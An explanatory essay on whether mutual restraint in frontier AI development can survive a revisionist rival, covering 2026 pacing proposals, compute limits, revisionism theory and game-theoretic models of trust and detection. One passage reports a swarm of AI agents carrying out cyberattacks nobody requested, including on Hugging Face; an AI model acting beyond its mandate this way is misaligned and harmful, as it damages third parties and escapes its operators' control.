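# Whether mutual restraint in AI development can hold when one party has revisionist aims

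## What restraint in AI development would mean, and why a rival's aims matter

Mutual restraint in AI development is an arrangement in which two or more parties, usually states, each hold back their work on advanced AI on condition that the others do too. Governments have limited warships, missiles and nuclear warheads in this way. Since the summer of 2026, employees and heads of the leading AI companies have called for the tools to do something similar with AI.

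Suppose two states agree not to train any AI model above a set size. The first is broadly content with the current international order and wants powerful AI mainly to protect what it has. The second wants to overturn that order and will take risks to do it. Both signed because they fear that a race would produce systems nobody can control, and while the limit holds, each has more time to make its systems safe. But the limit also tends to preserve the balance of power, which the second state wants to change. If a larger model promised a decisive strategic advantage (a lead big enough to impose its will on all the others), the second state would have an extra motive to train one in secret. The first state knows this, so it has to keep asking whether its own restraint makes it safer or lets its rival gain that advantage. If it starts to hedge against cheating, the second state has a reason to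 hedge as well.

Researchers have drafted similar agreements. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that states halt dangerous advances in AI capability while people keep access to current, safe applications. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human ability.

### Models, training runs and chips

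A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, so older models lose the label as better ones appear. Developers make a frontier model through a training run, in which computers process enormous quantities of text and other data and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, to improve its outputs. The first stage, pretraining, gives the model its basic abilities. It is also the slowest and most expensive, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

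Compute is the computing power that AI development takes. Engineers measure it in chips or in operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that a chip performs. Some round numbers illustrate why frontier AI needs so many chips. Suppose that a training run takes 10²⁶ operations, and that a good AI chip can perform 10¹⁵ a second but manages 40% of that in practice. A single chip would need about 8,000 years. To finish in 100 days, the developer would need roughly 29,000 chips running at once, which would draw as much electricity as a town. A run ten times larger would need ten times as many chips or take ten times as long.

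The AI company Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient in developing frontier models. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains, so a developer with a modest stock of chips cannot gradually reach the frontier. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, points out that frontier AI depends on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives anyone trying to restrain it significant leverage.

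### Pausing, pacing and smaller steps

In a pause, developers stop training AI models above an agreed level, and the pause can be conditional. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, sets out an early version for companies. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, a developer whose model fails the tests stops certain research and development, and the other developers receive a warning. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, called for a much stricter measure, a moratorium on superintelligence. It collected more than 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety.

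Pacing means slowing frontier development without stopping it. Larsen and Dean (2026) describe one way to do this in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The companies would then shift compute from research that makes models more capable to other work, such as serving customers or safety research. In their example, capabilities research falls from 64% to 19% of compute. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the point at which AI systems doing AI research drive progress at a runaway pace, by a year. They think a year is most likely not enough.

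Their scheme shows a weakness in the agreement between the two imaginary states. A limit on the size of any one training run still lets each state use its remaining chips for experiments, and good experiments can make the next permitted model more capable without a larger training run.

Withholding a finished model from the public does not count as pacing, as ChinaTalk notes, because capabilities keep growing inside the company. People easily confuse the two. When Elon Musk, who runs a frontier developer, endorsed pacing in September 2026, he added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from public use, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The difference matters greatly between rival states, because a promise not to release a model does little to reassure a government that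 fears what its rival might do with it in secret.

A ban on particular uses forbids people from doing certain things with AI models, such as letting one order a nuclear launch, but doesn't restrict the models themselves. A confidence-building measure gives each side information, or a way to ask for it, without limiting models or their uses, so that neither side mistakes an accident for an attack. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 to prevent such mistakes, and the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends an "AI red phone" between Washington and Beijing.

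A state could pause or slow down by itself, but Carlsmith explains why that may achieve little. A leader can use its lead for safety work only until its rivals catch up, and an actor that drops out of the race leaves the others to create the same danger. This is why there is interest in restraint by several parties together, though it leaves each party exposed if another cheats. A state loses almost nothing if a rival never answers a hotline, but it may lose its whole position if it keeps to a pause while the rival continues training. It therefore needs to know far more about the rival's intentions before it agrees to a pause.

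### Arms control, deterrence and strategic stability

Arms control is cooperation between rivals to limit the weapons that they build, hold or use, so that war becomes less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated nuclear limits even while each kept thousands of warheads ready for use against the other. Arms control requires that each side prefers the limit to no limit and can check on the other. The Council on Foreign Relations applied the term AI arms control to the kind of slowdown that Anthropic has discussed. The company's own conditions fit the term, since well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The Toda Peace Institute also wants negotiators to draw on arms-control experience when they design verification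 for rivals who have little trust in each other. However, a limit on frontier models would sacrifice commercial revenue in a way that a limit on warheads does not, because the models also write software and serve paying customers.

Deterrence means preventing an act by making its expected penalty exceed its expected gain. If a state would gain *G* by breaking a training limit, and its rivals would detect the breach and impose a penalty *C* with probability *p*, the threat deters when *p* × *C* is greater than *G*. The penalty might be sanctions, a resumed race or, in some proposals, sabotage of the offender's data centres. An even chance of a penalty of 100 gives an expected penalty of 50, which would deter a state that values the breach at 30 but not one that values it at 80. A revisionist state is more likely to value the breach highly enough to break the limit, because it counts the changes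 it could force on others as part of its gain. Deterrence also requires the state to believe that it will escape the penalty if it complies, since otherwise the threat gives it no reason to comply.

Strategic stability is a condition in which no side sees an advantage in striking first or in rushing to build up its forces. During the Cold War, the standard way to achieve it was a nuclear force that could survive a surprise attack and strike back. For an agreement on AI, the main threat to stability is breakout, which means leaving or secretly breaking the agreement to gain a decisive lead before others can respond. If a cheat needs two years to turn forbidden training into a usable advantage, and the others can notice and catch up in six months, cheating gains little. If those figures are reversed, even a state with no wish to cheat has grounds for moving first, in case its rival does. The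 existing order can be stable in this sense and still be unfair, and a state that resents it may not regard its preservation as a benefit.

### The calls for pacing in 2026

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the view that this pressure exists as a consensus among the people building the technology.

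They made a modest request, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing. They did not call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, and Fortune (2026) described the wording as careful and slightly vague. Others have since tried to make the request more specific. The think tank IFP, for example, recommended that Washington use its talks with China to draw up joint guidelines and prepare verification measures.

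In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He cited AI's growing part in building its successors, and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. The victims included Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with roughly an employee's access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training.

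The letter's request was the same in September as when Fortune quoted it in July, while the number of signers had grown from about 1,200 to 1,386. Amodei has moved from a plan that relied on voluntary commitments towards a demand for law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines federal legislation that would include audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI. The speed limit would be a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far superintelligence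 may exceed human intelligence, which society could relax as confidence in safety measures grows, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model built by his group, the AI Futures Project, to estimate how much such steps would slow AI development. In the model, the six-week delay, with other research continuing, pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of two or three days, though he thinks the model understates this slightly. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by about two months. These are medians of very wide distributions, from a group that wants a stronger policy, and nobody can yet test them. Still, the small estimated effect of the six-week delay is a reason not to judge restraint by the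 length of the announced stop.

Much of Lifland and Amodei's disagreement about what should come next concerns China. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Amodei thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways of slowing China down. Lifland would pause as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington is serious, and then negotiate. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the competition allowed.

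### Two different questions

On 8 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause because "the Chinese won't pause". At about the same time, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published a commentary saying that before Washington talks about rules, it must prove that they are equally effective against American companies. The Center for American Progress, which reports both remarks, argues that the United States already meets most of the Chinese demand, partly because American models face far more restrictions in the United States than Chinese ones do. The two remarks raise different problems, since Bessent was predicting a rival's conduct while CCTV was objecting to the terms.

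Wanting to change the international order is different from refusing equal terms, and each raises its own question about whether mutual restraint can survive. The first question is about a state's aims and what it would do with an advantage. The second is about the contents of the agreement, meaning how much each party gives up, who inspects whom, and who stays ahead when the limit takes effect.

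Revisionist aims and a refusal of equal terms are separate problems. A revisionist state might sign an equal treaty because it needs time to catch up, while a state content with the existing order might refuse one because it is ahead and means to stay there. Amodei's plan partly resembles the second case, since he wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping export controls that restrict Chinese developers' access to advanced chips. He has security reasons for this, but a Chinese negotiator could fairly call the terms unequal. Carlsmith describes another kind of actor, whose values or beliefs lead it to race whatever the others do, and which would not want a general slowdown even if one were on offer. Such an actor need not be revisionist, since it may simply not believe in the danger.

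Which state is revisionist is disputed, and Bessent's remark does not show why China would refuse a pause. China might accept a fairer treaty if it objects because a pause would lock in an American lead, but not if it objects because it wants to overturn the present order.

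## What makes a state revisionist, and how others can tell

A revisionist state wants to change the existing rules or the distribution of territory, power or status, and will accept losses or risk to do so. A status-quo state is broadly content with these arrangements and arms mainly to keep what it has. Almost every government would like to change something about the world, so the distinction depends largely on how much a state will sacrifice or risk for that change. A government that prepares to fight for a neighbour's province is revisionist, while yearly complaints about its voting share at the International Monetary Fund are not enough to show that it is.

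Realists, who explain world politics mainly by states' power and the lack of any government above them, have long used some version of this distinction. *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller 1994) lists several, including E. H. Carr's contrast between satisfied and dissatisfied powers and Henry Kissinger's between status-quo and revolutionary states. Schweller thought that later realists had lost sight of the distinction. Kenneth Waltz, the most influential of them, had argued that states care first about maintaining their positions, but Schweller objected that this holds only for states that already like their positions.

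Schweller's test compares the losses a state would accept to gain what it covets (*x*) with the losses it would accept to defend what it has (*y*). The state is revisionist if *x* − *y* is positive and status-quo if it is negative. A government that would accept losses of 20 to expand and 90 to keep its territory scores −70, and its neighbours can probably relax. A government that would accept losses of 80 to expand and 60 to keep what it has scores +20. The score doesn't show how much a state cares about either goal, since a state that would accept losses of 2 to expand and 1 to defend itself gets the same +1 as a state that would accept 91 and 90. Schweller therefore puts states that would accept only small losses for either goal in a separate category, which he calls lambs.

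He also ties revisionism to force. In his account, status-quo states may want more too, but they don't use military means to get it because the gains wouldn't be worth a war. The definition at the start of this discussion also includes states that accept heavy economic or diplomatic losses. This wider definition suits AI better because a state with a large enough technological lead might force changes on others without fighting.

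### Greed and fear

Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd, two other theorists of international security, sort states by why they want to expand. A greedy state wants to expand for reasons other than safety, such as wealth, prestige or ideology, and would still want to if nobody threatened it. A security seeker prefers mutual restraint to a race if it can be sure the other side is restrained too. Kydd built his theory of trust on this preference in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). He defines trust as the belief that a rival would rather return cooperation than exploit it.

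A state that seeks only security can still be revisionist. A state with an indefensible border may try to seize the hills beyond it, and a state that fears falling behind may try to overturn the balance of power. Taliaferro argues in *Security Seeking under Anarchy* that states often expand because their leaders wrongly believe that aggression is the only way to be safe. Rivals have a chance of satisfying such a state with a credible promise of safety, whereas a greedy state would accept the promise and then ask for more.

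The right policy therefore depends on whether a state is greedy or insecure. *Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) explains that the standard advice for facing a greedy state is to deter it. If China and Russia are greedy, the United States should strengthen its military advantages, make its resolve clear and try to weaken them. But if they are insecure, the same measures may frighten them into arming further. This is the security dilemma, in which a state that only wants to protect itself makes another state feel threatened.

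The security dilemma depends on uncertainty, as Schweller argued in *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996). If all states sought only security and all of them knew it, none would have anything to fear. If they knew that one of them was greedy, they would be in danger, but they would know to arm. Usually states are unsure whether any of the others is greedy, which makes it harder to decide whether to arm.

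### Limited and unlimited aims

Revisionist states also differ in how much they want. Schweller calls those with limited aims jackals and those with unlimited aims wolves. A jackal would sacrifice a lot to defend its possessions and somewhat more to add to them, so it avoids large risks and waits for opportunities. Hungary behaved this way before the Second World War. Germany helped it gain a strip of southern Slovakia in 1938 and Carpatho-Ukraine in 1939. In return, Hungary aligned its foreign policy with Germany's and left the League of Nations, so a state with limited aims still helped a far more dangerous one.

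A wolf state values what it wants far more than what it has. Hitler told his commanders on the eve of war, "We have nothing to lose; we have everything to gain." A threat of punishment does little to restrain a leader who thinks like this, because he cares little about what the punishment would take away. A jackal state would hate to lose what it has, so a threat is more likely to work.

A state's limited aims are less reassuring if AI makes expansion cheap. Imagine a state that would spend up to $20 billion to take a disputed island. If taking it would cost $50 billion, the state leaves the island alone and looks content. If an advantage in AI cut the cost to $10 billion, the state would have a reason to take the island, even though its wishes had not changed. Years of peaceful behaviour may therefore show only that expansion was too expensive.

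### Territory, power and rules

The term "revisionist" doesn't specify what a state wants to revise. In *Revising Order or Challenging the Balance of Military Power?*, Alexander Cooley, Daniel Nexon and Steven Ward (2019) distinguish wanting to change the military balance from wanting to change the rules and institutions of the international order. They call a state reformist if it wants different rules but accepts the balance, positionalist if it wants a stronger position but accepts the rules, and revolutionary if it wants to change both. Territorial claims don't fit this scheme neatly. A state may want one province for historical reasons and otherwise leave the balance and the rules much as they are, though taking the province by force would break an important rule.

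A reformist state might welcome an AI agreement, since negotiations would give it a part in writing the rules for a new technology. A positionalist state has more reason to object, even if it likes the present rules, because a limit on frontier AI tends to preserve the ranking of states it wants to change.

In *Embedded Revisionism*, Stacie Goddard (2018) argues that a dissatisfied state's strategy depends on its position in the network of international institutions, which helps explain why states with similar complaints act differently. A state with good access to those institutions tends to pursue change through them, while one without it is more likely to leave or, in the worst case, turn to violence, as Japan did in the 1930s. If she is right, shutting a dissatisfied state out of the bodies that govern AI could make its revisionism more dangerous.

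### Why aims are hard to read

A government usually begins with what its rival is building, but it often learns very little about the rival's aims from this. Suppose analysts put the chance that a rival is greedy at 30%, and the rival then builds an enormous AI data centre. Say the probability that a greedy state would build one is 95%, and the probability that a frightened security seeker would is 90%. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the analysts should raise their estimate only to about 31%.

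It is even harder to infer a state's aims from its AI programme than from many older weapons. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, point out that people can use the same model for legal work, phishing attacks and protein design within a single day. An inspector who counted the hardware would see no change. Dodge and Hochberg use this to argue against arms control, but the same fact also makes a rival's aims harder to judge with confidence. A state might want the same model for hospitals, defence or conquest, and might not yet have decided.

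Statements help only a little, since a greedy state also has reason to call itself peaceful. Domestic politics can reveal more. Kydd argued in *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997) that democracies can show peaceful aims more easily because outsiders can follow their policy debates. Secrecy in AI development removes some of this advantage. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay critical of American policy, describes leading American companies and their government as moving towards closed development. Under the conditions it describes, other governments, including allies, would struggle to judge how close anyone was to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most tasks.

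Even Hitler's aims took years to become clear. Stephen Walt argues that they remained ambiguous until the Munich agreement of September 1938, which gave Germany the mainly German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia. Until then, an observer could believe that Hitler wanted only to unite German speakers. Walt was replying to scholars who criticise the democracies for reacting slowly despite plenty of warning, and Schweller finds his reply convincing. The democracies responded vigorously after Hitler occupied Prague, whose people were mostly Czech, in March 1939, but Germany had already gained a great deal by then.

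Aims also change. The great powers of Europe all accepted the settlement of 1815, and for decades they managed their disputes through the Concert of Europe, a loose system of consultation. Schweller traces the return of balance-of-power politics to the Crimean War of the 1850s, when a revitalised France no longer accepted the settlement and wanted its old dominance back. A new leader can also turn a state away from revisionism, as Mikhail Gorbachev did in the Soviet Union in the 1980s. A reading of a rival's aims that was accurate when it signed an AI agreement may therefore be out of date ten years later, particularly if AI has made the rival much stronger.

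### China

In *Is China a Status Quo Power?* (2003), Alastair Iain Johnston, a specialist on Chinese foreign policy, tried to judge from China's conduct whether it was revisionist. He asked whether China joined international institutions, followed their rules and tried to change those rules once inside. He also asked whether its leaders wanted a radical redistribution of power and were acting to bring one about. He found that China was more integrated into international institutions than ever before, and he found little clear evidence that it was revisionist.

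China has become far more powerful since then. In *China in a World of Orders* (2019), Johnston questioned the idea of a single international order that a state either supports or opposes. He described several orders, in fields such as trade, arms and the environment, and found that China's support varied among them. For example, it strongly supports the rules that protect state sovereignty and opposes those that promote liberal democracy. On this view, China can be revisionist in one field and not in another.

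People who call China revisionist point first to Taiwan, a self-governing democracy that Beijing claims. A 2005 Chinese law provides for the use of "non-peaceful means" if peaceful unification becomes impossible. China says Taiwan already belongs to it, so unification would restore its territory rather than extend it. But the definition of a revisionist state concerns the existing distribution, and Beijing doesn't control Taiwan. If China is ready to fight to change that, it is revisionist about Taiwan, whatever the merits of its legal claim. This doesn't settle whether its aims go much further.

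Dodge and Hochberg think China has revisionist aims. They describe American and Chinese goals for world order as fundamentally at odds, and they say the Chinese Communist Party is investing in military and technological capabilities to pursue its goals, including by planning an invasion of Taiwan. They also accuse China of accepting the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding enforcement, and they expect it to treat an AI treaty the same way. Some of their other evidence is less useful for telling a greedy state from a fearful one. In a passage they say was largely written by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, they cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that used another Anthropic product to spy on about 30 targets and broke into roughly four. Espionage is hostile, but states that are satisfied with the existing order or afraid of their rivals also spy on each other.

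The Chinese government describes itself as a reformer. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a global action plan for governing AI and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. In September Xi Jinping launched a Global Governance Initiative, and in the accompanying concept paper the government denies wanting to overturn the existing order or build a separate one outside it. This is the language one would expect from a reformist state in Cooley, Nexon and Ward's sense. Dodge and Hochberg instead see the proposed AI organisation as a rival institution in which Beijing would set the rules.

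Both descriptions could be accurate. An essay in Russia in Global Affairs observes that states which have risen quickly naturally want more say in international negotiations, and talk about making the system more democratic and about the evils of domination by one state. A state might propose a new organisation for AI because it wants a fairer share or because it wants to dominate. The proposal is evidence of what China wants from the rules, but other governments can learn very little from it about what China would do with a decisive lead.

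### Russia since 2022

Russia is an easier case by the definition, though its motive is difficult to determine. It invaded Ukraine in February 2022 to change the distribution of territory and power in Europe, and it has suffered enormous casualties and severe sanctions as a result.

Months before invading Ukraine, Russia demanded that NATO rule out further enlargement and withdraw forces from eastern Europe. John Mearsheimer, a realist, blames the war mainly on the West's attempt to bring Ukraine into its camp. His broader theory, offensive realism, holds that aggressive expansion often makes states safer, so even a huge gamble might be motivated by fear. Defensive realists think expansion usually backfires. According to Rendall (2022), they often attribute risky aggression to domestic politics or misguided ideas, and critics attack these explanations as ad hoc. Rendall himself regards the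 war on Ukraine as risky aggression that a search for security doesn't explain.

Russia's conduct since the invasion gives his view some support. In September 2022 it declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia, including land that its army did not hold. A government that wanted only a neutral Ukraine had no need to do this, and the annexation made a settlement harder. A defender of the security explanation could answer that Russia wanted a buffer and no longer trusted any promise of neutrality. Russia probably has both motives, so it illustrates Glaser's warning in Foreign Affairs against assuming that every state is either a greedy expansionist or a security seeker.

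### The United States

Many accounts treat the United States as the leading status-quo state because it did more than any other country to build the present order, but its AI policy complicates that classification. In January 2025 President Trump signed an order that made it US policy to sustain and enhance American global dominance in AI. The administration titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and in the foreword Trump described unchallenged technological dominance as a matter of national security.

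American officials could fairly reply that the country already leads, so staying ahead preserves the existing distribution of power. This reply works if they aim to keep roughly the present lead. It works less well if they aim for a decisive strategic advantage, which would change the distribution of power more than almost anything else a state could do. The Cairo Review essay contends that American officials now believe the country whose company reaches AGI first will gain such an advantage, and that this belief guides their policy. It puts the cost of disruption from American chip controls, in place since 2022, at hundreds of billions of dollars for the semiconductor industry. The figure comes from a critic who shows no calculation, but if it is anywhere near right, Washington is willing to accept a considerable cost to keep or widen its lead.

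In Cooley, Nexon and Ward's terms, the United States would be positionalist if it sought permanent dominance through AI while defending most current rules. Schweller's narrower definition would probably not count this as revisionist, because export controls and data centres are not military force. But the United States has not consistently ruled out using force to gain territory. In January 2025 Trump declined to rule it out as a way to acquire Greenland, which is part of the Danish kingdom, though a year later he said he would not use force.

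Each government's fear can also increase the other's. The Cairo Review essay warns that if Beijing believed American companies using chips made in Taiwan were close to AGI, it might take action against Taiwan that it would not otherwise have considered. An American analyst might then conclude that China had been greedy all along, even though it had attacked out of fear of American dominance.

### A label for rivals

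Some critics would drop the word "revisionist". They argue that powerful states write the rules to suit themselves, call the result the status quo, and describe anyone who objects as a threat to order. Schweller partly agrees. He says the states happiest with an order are usually the ones that created it, and he concedes that "revisionist" and "status quo" are both somewhat nebulous terms.

Critics of the label can cite American strategy documents. As Dodge and Hochberg recount, the first Trump administration's national security strategy named China as a main revisionist challenger. The November 2025 strategy instead emphasised China's economic challenge, and the Pentagon's 2026 defence strategy described "a decent peace" with China as possible, on terms favourable to Americans that China could also accept. China did not become weaker or more contented in those years. Dodge and Hochberg conclude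 that the second Trump administration has misjudged Beijing, while a critic would conclude that the label depends on the mood in Washington. Either way, a government's use of the word is poor evidence about the state it describes.

The case for keeping the category is that a state's expensive actions are still evidence of its aims, whoever applies the label. The analysts who put the chance that their rival is greedy at 30% might now see it annex a neighbour's province, at great expense and with no obvious gain in safety. If a greedy state would do this with a probability of 40% and a security seeker with a probability of only 5%, their estimate should rise to about 77%, whereas the rival's data centre moved it by one percentage point. These numbers are invented, and real analysts would argue fiercely over them, especially over how often fear alone leads states to annex territory. But the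 annexation would be uninformative only if security seekers did such things as often as greedy states, which seems very hard to defend.

Restraint can be informative in the same way when a state gives up something that a greedy state would have refused to give up. Both kinds of evidence are more useful for answering narrow questions than for judging a state as a whole. China's preparations around Taiwan, for instance, give other governments a fair idea of what it might sacrifice to gain Taiwan. They are much weaker evidence of what it would risk to gain a decisive lead in AI, since a state could badly want the island and still fear an uncontrolled AI race as much as its rivals do.

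## When holding back is rational against a rival of unknown aims

A government rarely knows a rival's aims for certain, so before it signs an AI agreement it has to decide how much doubt it can accept. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps with that decision. How much doubt is acceptable depends on what the government stands to gain or lose, and on its chances of detecting cheating early enough to recover.

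### Three games

Suppose states A and B each choose whether to hold back on frontier AI or race, without knowing the other's choice. A payoff is a number for how much a state likes an outcome. Each cell in the tables below gives A's payoff first and B's second. Only the ranking of each state's payoffs matters until the analysis includes probabilities.

The stag hunt comes from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will trap a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others go hungry. Every hunter would rather have his share of the stag than a rabbit, so he has no reason to leave unless he thinks someone else will. Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, applied the story to states that would all prefer disarmament to an arms race but can't be sure of one another.

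| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | −4, 2 |
| A races | 2, −4 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and −4 by holding back. Mutual restraint and an all-out race are therefore both equilibria, meaning that neither state can do better by changing only its own choice.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state prefers mutual restraint to a race but most prefers to race while the other holds back.

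| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2, 2 | −4, 6 |
| A races | 6, −4 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A does better by racing, since it gets 6 instead of 2 if B holds back and 0 instead of −4 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 0, although each would get 2 if both held back.

If the states expect to face this choice repeatedly, each can threaten to answer a breach by racing in the next round, and this threat can make restraint worthwhile. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes a case in which such a threat fails. Two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and a dead victim can't retaliate. A state that cheated its way to a decisive strategic advantage would similarly have little to fear from retaliation.

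In deadlock, at least one state prefers a race to mutual restraint. Below, A has the same payoffs as in the stag hunt, while B values a race at 2.5 and mutual restraint at 2.

| Deadlock | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 2 | −4, 6 |
| A races | 2, −4 | 1, 2.5 |

B races whatever A does, so A should race too. Better information wouldn't make the agreement hold, because it would only confirm that B doesn't want it. A real government knows its own payoffs but has to guess its rival's, so it may not know which of these games it is playing.

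### The security dilemma

Even states that all prefer restraint can fail to achieve it. The main reason Jervis gives is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself threaten others. People within a country can usually avoid this problem. Bars on a householder's windows, for example, alarm only burglars. But Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, and that navy inevitably threatened any country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies. When Germany built a large fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary complained that German naval superiority would expose Britain to conquest by the German army, while no British naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis points out that the foreign secretary overlooked the British navy's ability to hold German trade and colonies hostage in any quarrel.

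Some governments don't consider mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memo of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and it recommended building. It didn't mention the possibility that neither would build.

Jervis argues that fear of exploitation is the strongest driver of the security dilemma, so a state that can survive a rival's cheating can be more trusting. After the Napoleonic Wars, the sea protected Britain well enough that it could wait for an aggressor to reveal itself. Austria had powerful neighbours on its borders and might not have survived the wait. American officials later had a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union gain a lead, while supporters thought this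 would almost certainly end in catastrophe. People disagree about AI in the same way, and those who expect a short lead to bring a decisive strategic advantage see very little room for error.

The severity of the security dilemma also varies with technology, as Charles Glaser notes in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*. The dilemma eases when defence is easier than attack, and when others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Offensive and defensive AI are hard to tell apart because the same model can serve either purpose. Nobody yet knows whether the most advanced systems would favour attackers or defenders.

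### Spirals and aggressors

In an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted two accounts of how governments cause the conflicts they are trying to prevent. In the spiral model, a government threatens its rival, expecting it to back down. The rival wanted only to be safe, but it takes the threat as proof of hostility and arms itself, which the first government takes as proof that the threat was justified. In the deterrence model, a government makes concessions, expecting them to satisfy its rival. The rival wanted more all along, so it concludes that the government is weak and raises its demands. A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare describes the models as opposite in substance but similar in kind, since in both a government wrongly expects its policy to make the rival comply.

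A 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty shows the thinking that feeds a spiral. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said the treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and Senator Tom Connally compared it to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. An official who thinks this way will treat any objection from Moscow as an admission of guilt, even if it comes from fear. British leaders made the opposite mistake in the 1930s, when they followed a policy that would have suited a Germany that wanted only security. Jervis thinks their beliefs about the causes of the First World War predisposed them to see Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances.

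A spiral can develop even when everyone reasons well, and Glaser regards the security dilemma as its rational foundation. The models can also overlap. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe how a state that despises its rival as cowardly may bully it until the rival resists, and how earlier appeasement can encourage that contempt.

Threats and concessions are therefore both risky when a rival's aims are unknown. An agreement to hold back only while the other side does reduces both risks, because it neither threatens the rival nor concedes anything without getting something in return. But if one side cheats, it can still exploit the other until the other finds out.

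### How much confidence a security seeker needs

Suppose that A is a security seeker and doesn't know whether B is one too. Let *q* be the probability that it is. A security-seeking B will keep the agreement, and a revisionist B will always cheat. A's possible payoffs are:

- *M* if both hold back
- *T* if A races while B holds back
- *R* if both race
- *E* if A holds back and B exploits it

Let *d* be the chance that A catches the cheating in time to fall back to *R*. If A finds out only after B has gained its advantage, that counts as a failure to detect.

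If A holds back, its expected payoff is

*qM* + (1 − *q*)[*dR* + (1 − *d*)*E*].

If A races, its expected payoff is

*qT* + (1 − *q*)*R*.

Compared with racing, holding back gains *M* − *T* against a security seeker and loses (1 − *d*)(*R* − *E*) against a revisionist. Weighting the gain by *q* and the loss by 1 − *q*, and then solving for *q*, gives the condition under which restraint pays:

*q* ≥ (1 − *d*)(*R* − *E*) / [(*M* − *T*) + (1 − *d*)(*R* − *E*)].

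With the stag hunt payoffs (*M* = 3, *T* = 2, *R* = 1 and *E* = −4), the gain is 1 and the loss without detection is 5.

| Chance of catching a cheat in time | A's expected payoff if it holds back and B cheats | Confidence A needs that B is a security seeker |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −4 | 83% |
| 80% | 0 | 50% |
| 95% | 0.75 | 20% |

The analysts imagined earlier put the chance that their rival was greedy at 30%, so they were 70% confident that it was a security seeker. At that level of confidence, they should reject an agreement they cannot check but accept one with an 80% chance of timely detection. After the rival annexed a province, their confidence would have dropped to about 23%, which is far too low for restraint at 80% detection but just enough at 95%. With these payoffs, at least, good detection can make restraint sensible even towards a rival that looks rather dangerous.

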